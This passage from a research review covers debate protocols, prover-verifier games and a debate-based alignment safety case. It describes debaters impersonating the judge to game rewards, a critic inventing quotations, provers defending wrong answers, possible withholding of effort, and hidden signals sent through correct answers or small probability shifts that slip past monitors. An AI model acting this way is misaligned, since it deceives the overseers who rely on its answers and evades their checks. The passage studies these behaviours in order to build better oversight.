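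| The second fails on half of the first's failures | 7.3% | 14.5% |
| Same inability, independent dishonesty | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Identical failures | 14.5% | 0% |

When both provers give the same wrong answer, nothing triggers the dispute procedure, and the client accepts a falsehood that looks as well supported as any true answer. The client also can't use the number of disputes to judge how well the arrangement is working, because disputes become rarer and undetected errors more common going down the table. Two provers might hardly ever disagree because they are effectively the same prover.

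Testers can estimate the overlap between two provers' errors by giving both provers questions with known answers and counting how often they fail together. The estimate will probably be too low if these questions are easier than the ones people need help with. On open-ended questions, provers that make unrelated mistakes will usually give different wrong answers, which at least starts a dispute. Using models from different developers should also reduce the overlap, though models trained on much the same text will share some errors.

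It also helps if a prover admits that it doesn't know. On a test of factual knowledge without web access, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the earlier Mythos 5, and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. The test adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, so the two models scored about the same. For a client with two copies of the model, a wrong answer is worse than an abstention by more than this scoring reflects. The hospital asks a pharmacist when both copies say "I don't know", but if they make the same mistake, the patient goes home with the wrong dose.

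Some protocols depend less on the overlap. When the client can play Bob's part itself, as in the sampling debate with majority votes, only Alice's failures remain. She still fails on 145 questions in 1,000, but if people judge the final parts correctly, repeated questioning will very probably lead the client to reject her claim on each of those questions.

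## Whether debate training produces honesty

A developer who cannot find an honest model could try to train one. The model debates copies of itself many times and earns a reward whenever it wins. If telling the truth is the best way to win, the model should learn to tell the truth.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, pointed out how much depends on whether honest arguments win. With enough training, a debater who may defend any position will choose the one most likely to win. Some positions may be harder to defend for reasons unrelated to their truth, for instance because the argument has more parts. Suppose judges accept a simple, false explanation of a plane crash 60% of the time, and the true explanation, which involves five separate failures, only 50% of the time. Training would then teach the model to give the false explanation, however well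 it understood the crash.

Hubinger also noticed that, in the version of debate he analysed, the second debater has to defend the second most likely answer, and so has to argue for things it doesn't believe. Prover-estimator debate avoids this, because Bob only estimates probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that when Alice answers everything correctly, Bob's best reply is to give truthful estimates. With ρ = 2 and three rounds, a Bob who gives a true claim a probability of zero ends up at least 1/16 worse off than a truthful Bob.

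### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to establish to rely on this kind of training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for example by faking data. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It spends about 12 hours on a task that would take a person one to two weeks and sends back a paper, then the company resets the datacentre.

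The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better with any other strategy.
2. In every such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. While the company uses the agent, continued training keeps its error rate below a slightly higher figure, ε.
4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

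Buhl and colleagues do not think the argument is strong with current techniques. They wrote the sketch partly to find out what evidence is missing.

### Honesty as correctness

In this safety case, honesty means "outputting correct answers". The definition doesn't refer to what the agent believes, so the developer doesn't have to decide whether a model has beliefs or find a neutral question that would reveal them. A limit on wrong answers also limits successful lies, whatever their motive. If the agent says something true that it believes is false, that doesn't count as an error, but it also does little damage.

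The drawback is that an ignorant agent and a lying one can have the same error rate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in each run and is wrong on 1% of them, and that sabotaging a project takes 30 bad actions in a single run. If the errors are independent accidents, the chance of 30 in one run is less than one in a million. An agent that chooses when to err could make no errors in two runs and 30 in the third, and its average error rate would still be 1%.

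Buhl and colleagues allow for deliberate errors by assuming that every error has the worst possible effect. They then argue that the agent cannot take enough bad actions in one run. But as the example shows, an average error rate does not limit the errors in each run, so the fourth claim needs further evidence about how errors cluster. They also propose training a separate "checker" version of the model to debate each finished paper several times, and using the paper only if it passes every time.

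Defining honesty as correctness also affects what the agent learns. In prover-estimator debate, Alice has to say whether the main claim is true or false, so she has to guess when she doesn't know. She is penalized as much for a sincere mistake as for a lie. Training therefore encourages her to know more, but gives her no particular reason to admit what she doesn't know.

Buhl and colleagues use "honesty" differently when they suggest that a protocol aiming "only for honesty rather than accuracy" might not need the stability assumption. There it must mean something closer to sincerity.

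### Correct according to whom

Debate is for cases where the developer cannot check the agent's answers, so Buhl and colleagues compare the agent with a reference computation, M. M lays out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge assess the end of each line of argument. In the earlier example of a tree with 90 subclaims at each of three levels, M would need 729,000 judgements, too many to carry out in practice. Debate aims to reach the same answers by following one path through the tree.

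The second claim of the safety case then has two parts. The agent's answers in equilibrium must match those of a slightly perturbed M, and M must still give mostly true answers when slightly perturbed. Theorems about debate protocols address only the first part.

M would miss truths that nobody can defend step by step, such as an experienced researcher's sense that a project is promising. It could also accept false claims. An argument might use "safe" to mean "causes no deaths" in one branch and "has no side effects" in another, and a judge who saw the end of only one branch would not notice the change. Cross-examination can catch such shifts in meaning, but prover-estimator debate does not. Judges' random mistakes should average out during training, but their shared biases will not.

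In practice, the agent learns to give the answer that people would reach after an exhaustive debate. Training rewards this answer even when the agent knows it is wrong, so in those cases the training target is neither sincerity nor correctness.

### Evidence that the model is not holding back

The first claim is hard to establish because training can reinforce only what a model does. If its reward stops rising, the model may have found the best strategy, or it may be avoiding strategies that would earn more. Buhl and colleagues say a developer needs evidence that the model is not giving up substantial reward. They don't know how to get this evidence, and they call its absence a major gap. They strongly expect that getting it will require new methods of examining models' internal workings.

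Defining honesty as correctness makes this problem more precise. The developer has to estimate how much more reward the model could have earned, but doesn't have to define scheming. This estimate is useful only if the reward is trustworthy, since a model that works harder for a flawed reward may become worse.

### What Alice's payoff reveals

For the second claim, a developer could use Theorem 6.2 of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. It guarantees that if nearly all questions have an 𝒜-provable and ρ-stable split, Alice is right on more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions in equilibrium. (This ε is a tolerance chosen for the theorem, and 5ε corresponds to the safety case's ε′.) In the proof, Alice is "dishonest" on a question whenever her answer is wrong, so honesty means correctness here too.

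The factor of five comes from adding up small allowances. The unit of payoff is 1/ρ^(d+1), and γ is the fraction of questions that Alice gets wrong.

- A strategy that answers correctly would earn her at least 1 − 2ε on average, since the conditions may fail on a few questions.
- Some Bob can hold her actual strategy to at most 1 − γ + ε.
- The Bob she faces may fall short of his best reply by up to ε, so she may earn up to 1 − γ + 2ε.
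- In an approximate equilibrium, she can't gain more than ε by switching to the correct strategy.

Therefore (1 − 2ε) − (1 − γ + 2ε) ≤ ε, so γ is at most 5ε. With ε = 0.01, an Alice who is wrong on 10% of questions earns at most 0.92 but could earn 0.98 by answering correctly. That difference is six times what an approximate equilibrium allows, so her training isn't finished.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a developer can tell from Alice's average payoff whether training has succeeded. If she averages at least 0.98 in this example against a nearly optimal Bob, she must be right on at least 96% of questions. The developer can learn this without knowing any of the answers, though people still have to judge the final subclaims. But if Bob is weak or holds back, Alice could do just as well while often being wrong.

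A low payoff is harder to interpret. Suppose Alice earns only 0.6. There are several possible explanations:

- She doesn't know the answers to many of the questions.
- She knows the main answers but can't answer the subclaims, or has only unstable arguments.
- She could learn to win, but training hasn't found the right strategy.
- She already could win, and avoids doing so.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss low payoffs as a sign that the models cannot produce suitable arguments, which covers the first two explanations. The theorem allows all four. It implies that if Alice falls short, either no strategy in 𝒜 meets the conditions or the debaters are not in equilibrium, which can happen because training has stalled or because the model is unwilling.

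A customer can reject such a model, but the developer has to choose a remedy. If Alice is unwilling to use her ability, more training could add to that ability without making her use it. Training with the correct answers, as Kenton and colleagues did with their critic, can reveal unused ability, but only where somebody has those answers.

### What debaters have learned so far

In the same experiments by Kenton and colleagues, with Gemini models on mathematics problems, Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge into her solutions when she trained without a critic. She did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's replies shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When Alice trained with Bob, these tricks did not appear, though she still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

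In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. She obeyed at first, though she sometimes revealed the instruction in remarks like "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". By the end of training she ignored the instruction, and her peak accuracy was about the same as without it. This supports the case for debate, because correct answers were the easier way to win on these problems. Kenton and colleagues consider it a mild test. A tendency to mislead that a model acquired in earlier training might be harder to remove than an instruction.

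When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered, Bob often made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A Bob instructed to mislead this judge kept inventing errors throughout training. When Alice could reply, her accuracy returned almost to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply. One model played both parts, so the same training that made it more accurate as Alice also taught it to bluff as Bob.

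Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained debaters in a similar way. Accuracy also rose in that study, but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that its problems were easier and that the model could solve most of them before training.

Training also depends on how accurate the judge's rewards are. In the three model pairings where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that it cut the rate at which judges approved wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. Wrong approvals matter more for training because they reinforce flawed reasoning, whereas wrongly rejecting a good solution only withholds a reward.

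### Training the verifier as well

Debate training normally leaves the judge unchanged, whereas a prover-verifier game trains both the prover and the verifier. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave a GPT-4-family model school mathematics problems and one of two roles. They rewarded the "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced a much smaller verifier, and the "sneaky" prover for convincing solutions with wrong answers. In each round, they trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it.

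Their definitions of completeness and soundness differ from the classical ones. Completeness requires the helpful prover to answer every question correctly and the verifier to accept every answer, so it includes the ability to find the truth. Soundness covers only provers from the same family of models, and the researchers tested it with a limited set of attacks. Their helpful prover is honest in the sense of being correct, because its reward depends on known answers.

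Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. A verifier a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round. After the first version, no attack on a verifier ten times larger succeeded within 8,000 training steps. As training went on, contractors with 45 seconds per solution became better at judging the helpful prover's work, but worse at judging the work of a model trained only for correct answers, whose solutions eventually became largely unintelligible.

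This clarity reduced accuracy. The prover trained to be checkable solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, suggested that the loss comes from asking one model to do both jobs. They first trained a "solver" only to get the right answer. They then trained a "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that a small verifier could check. With smaller models, they measured the following:

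| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One prover trained for both jobs | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found its solutions easier to check. They acknowledge that the single prover may have done badly partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its proof.

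Kim and Lee's "faithful" translator presents the solver's answer whether or not it is right. The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and on those the translator has to present a wrong answer. Kim and Lee note in their proof that the faithful and sneaky translators then have the same task, which is to trick the verifier into accepting an error. The user's protection comes entirely from the verifier.

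Both studies used known answers to train the verifier and the provers. The safety case is about questions whose answers nobody knows, so the verifier's skill would have to transfer to problems unlike those it was trained on.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tested deception without any training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answer to a graduate-level science question, chose a plausible wrong one, and defended it for up to 12 rounds to a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which acted as the verifier. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs (6.1%). When Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model and was instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 18 runs (9.1%). These rates apply only to these two sets of instructions, and a prover trained to deceive might succeed more often.

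### Correct arguments that serve another aim

Even if training works perfectly and the model never gives a wrong answer, it may still be able to choose between right ones. If a contract has dozens of unenforceable clauses and the client asks for one example, the model could name an even-numbered clause to signal "yes" about an unrelated matter and an odd-numbered one to signal "no". In either case the answer would be correct, the model would believe it, and the model would have followed the protocol.

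Holland and colleagues, at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, give the example of a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who wants the judge to blame neglected maintenance can win while choosing evidence that points towards that cause. In the safety case, choices like this add nothing to the error rate ε. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that debate might not catch true but subtly misleading claims in the agent's final paper.

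Holland and colleagues calculate how far a debater can shift its reports without drawing an objection in the version of doubly-efficient debate that allows for unsure judges. One debater, Alice, reports a probability for each step of a program, and the other, Bob, objects if it differs too much from his own estimate. To leak a hidden fact, Alice adds a small amount Δ to every report if the fact is true and subtracts it if the fact is false. When K, the program's sensitivity to errors, is 1, Bob's threshold for objecting is 1/300, or a third of a percentage point.

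Larger shifts reveal the fact sooner but are easier for Bob to notice. If Δ is below 1/2,400, the shift changes Alice's chance of winning by at most about 1.3 percentage points. If Δ equals Bob's threshold, she wins at most 51% of the time. As long as no step is nearly certain, the information in the record about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until it reaches a fixed share of the total. With Δ near 1/2,400, that takes roughly 6 million steps, ignoring constant factors. A shift of 0.04 percentage points is undetectable in any one step, but over millions of steps it shows up in the totals, as a slight bias in a coin would.

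The proposed remedy also lets Bob object if Alice's last W reports lean in one direction on average. Honest errors mostly cancel out, but a steady shift does not. With K = 1, a window of 256 steps is enough to detect a shift of 1/2,400. Alice then still wins with a true claim at least 60% of the time if she doesn't shift her reports, but wins at most one time in 150 if she shifts them by that much.

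Such an objection covers the whole window, so the judge has to do more work to settle it. With the published constants, settling a dispute about one step already takes about 20 million judgements. Examining each of the 256 steps as closely would take about 5 billion.

Holland and colleagues claim only that their remedy limits the strategy they studied. Shifts too small for the window would still go undetected, and Alice might also evade the check by reversing the direction of the shift on a schedule known to whoever reads the record. The check compares her reported probabilities with accurate ones, so it would not flag a model that named clause 212 instead of clause 87 when both were unenforceable.
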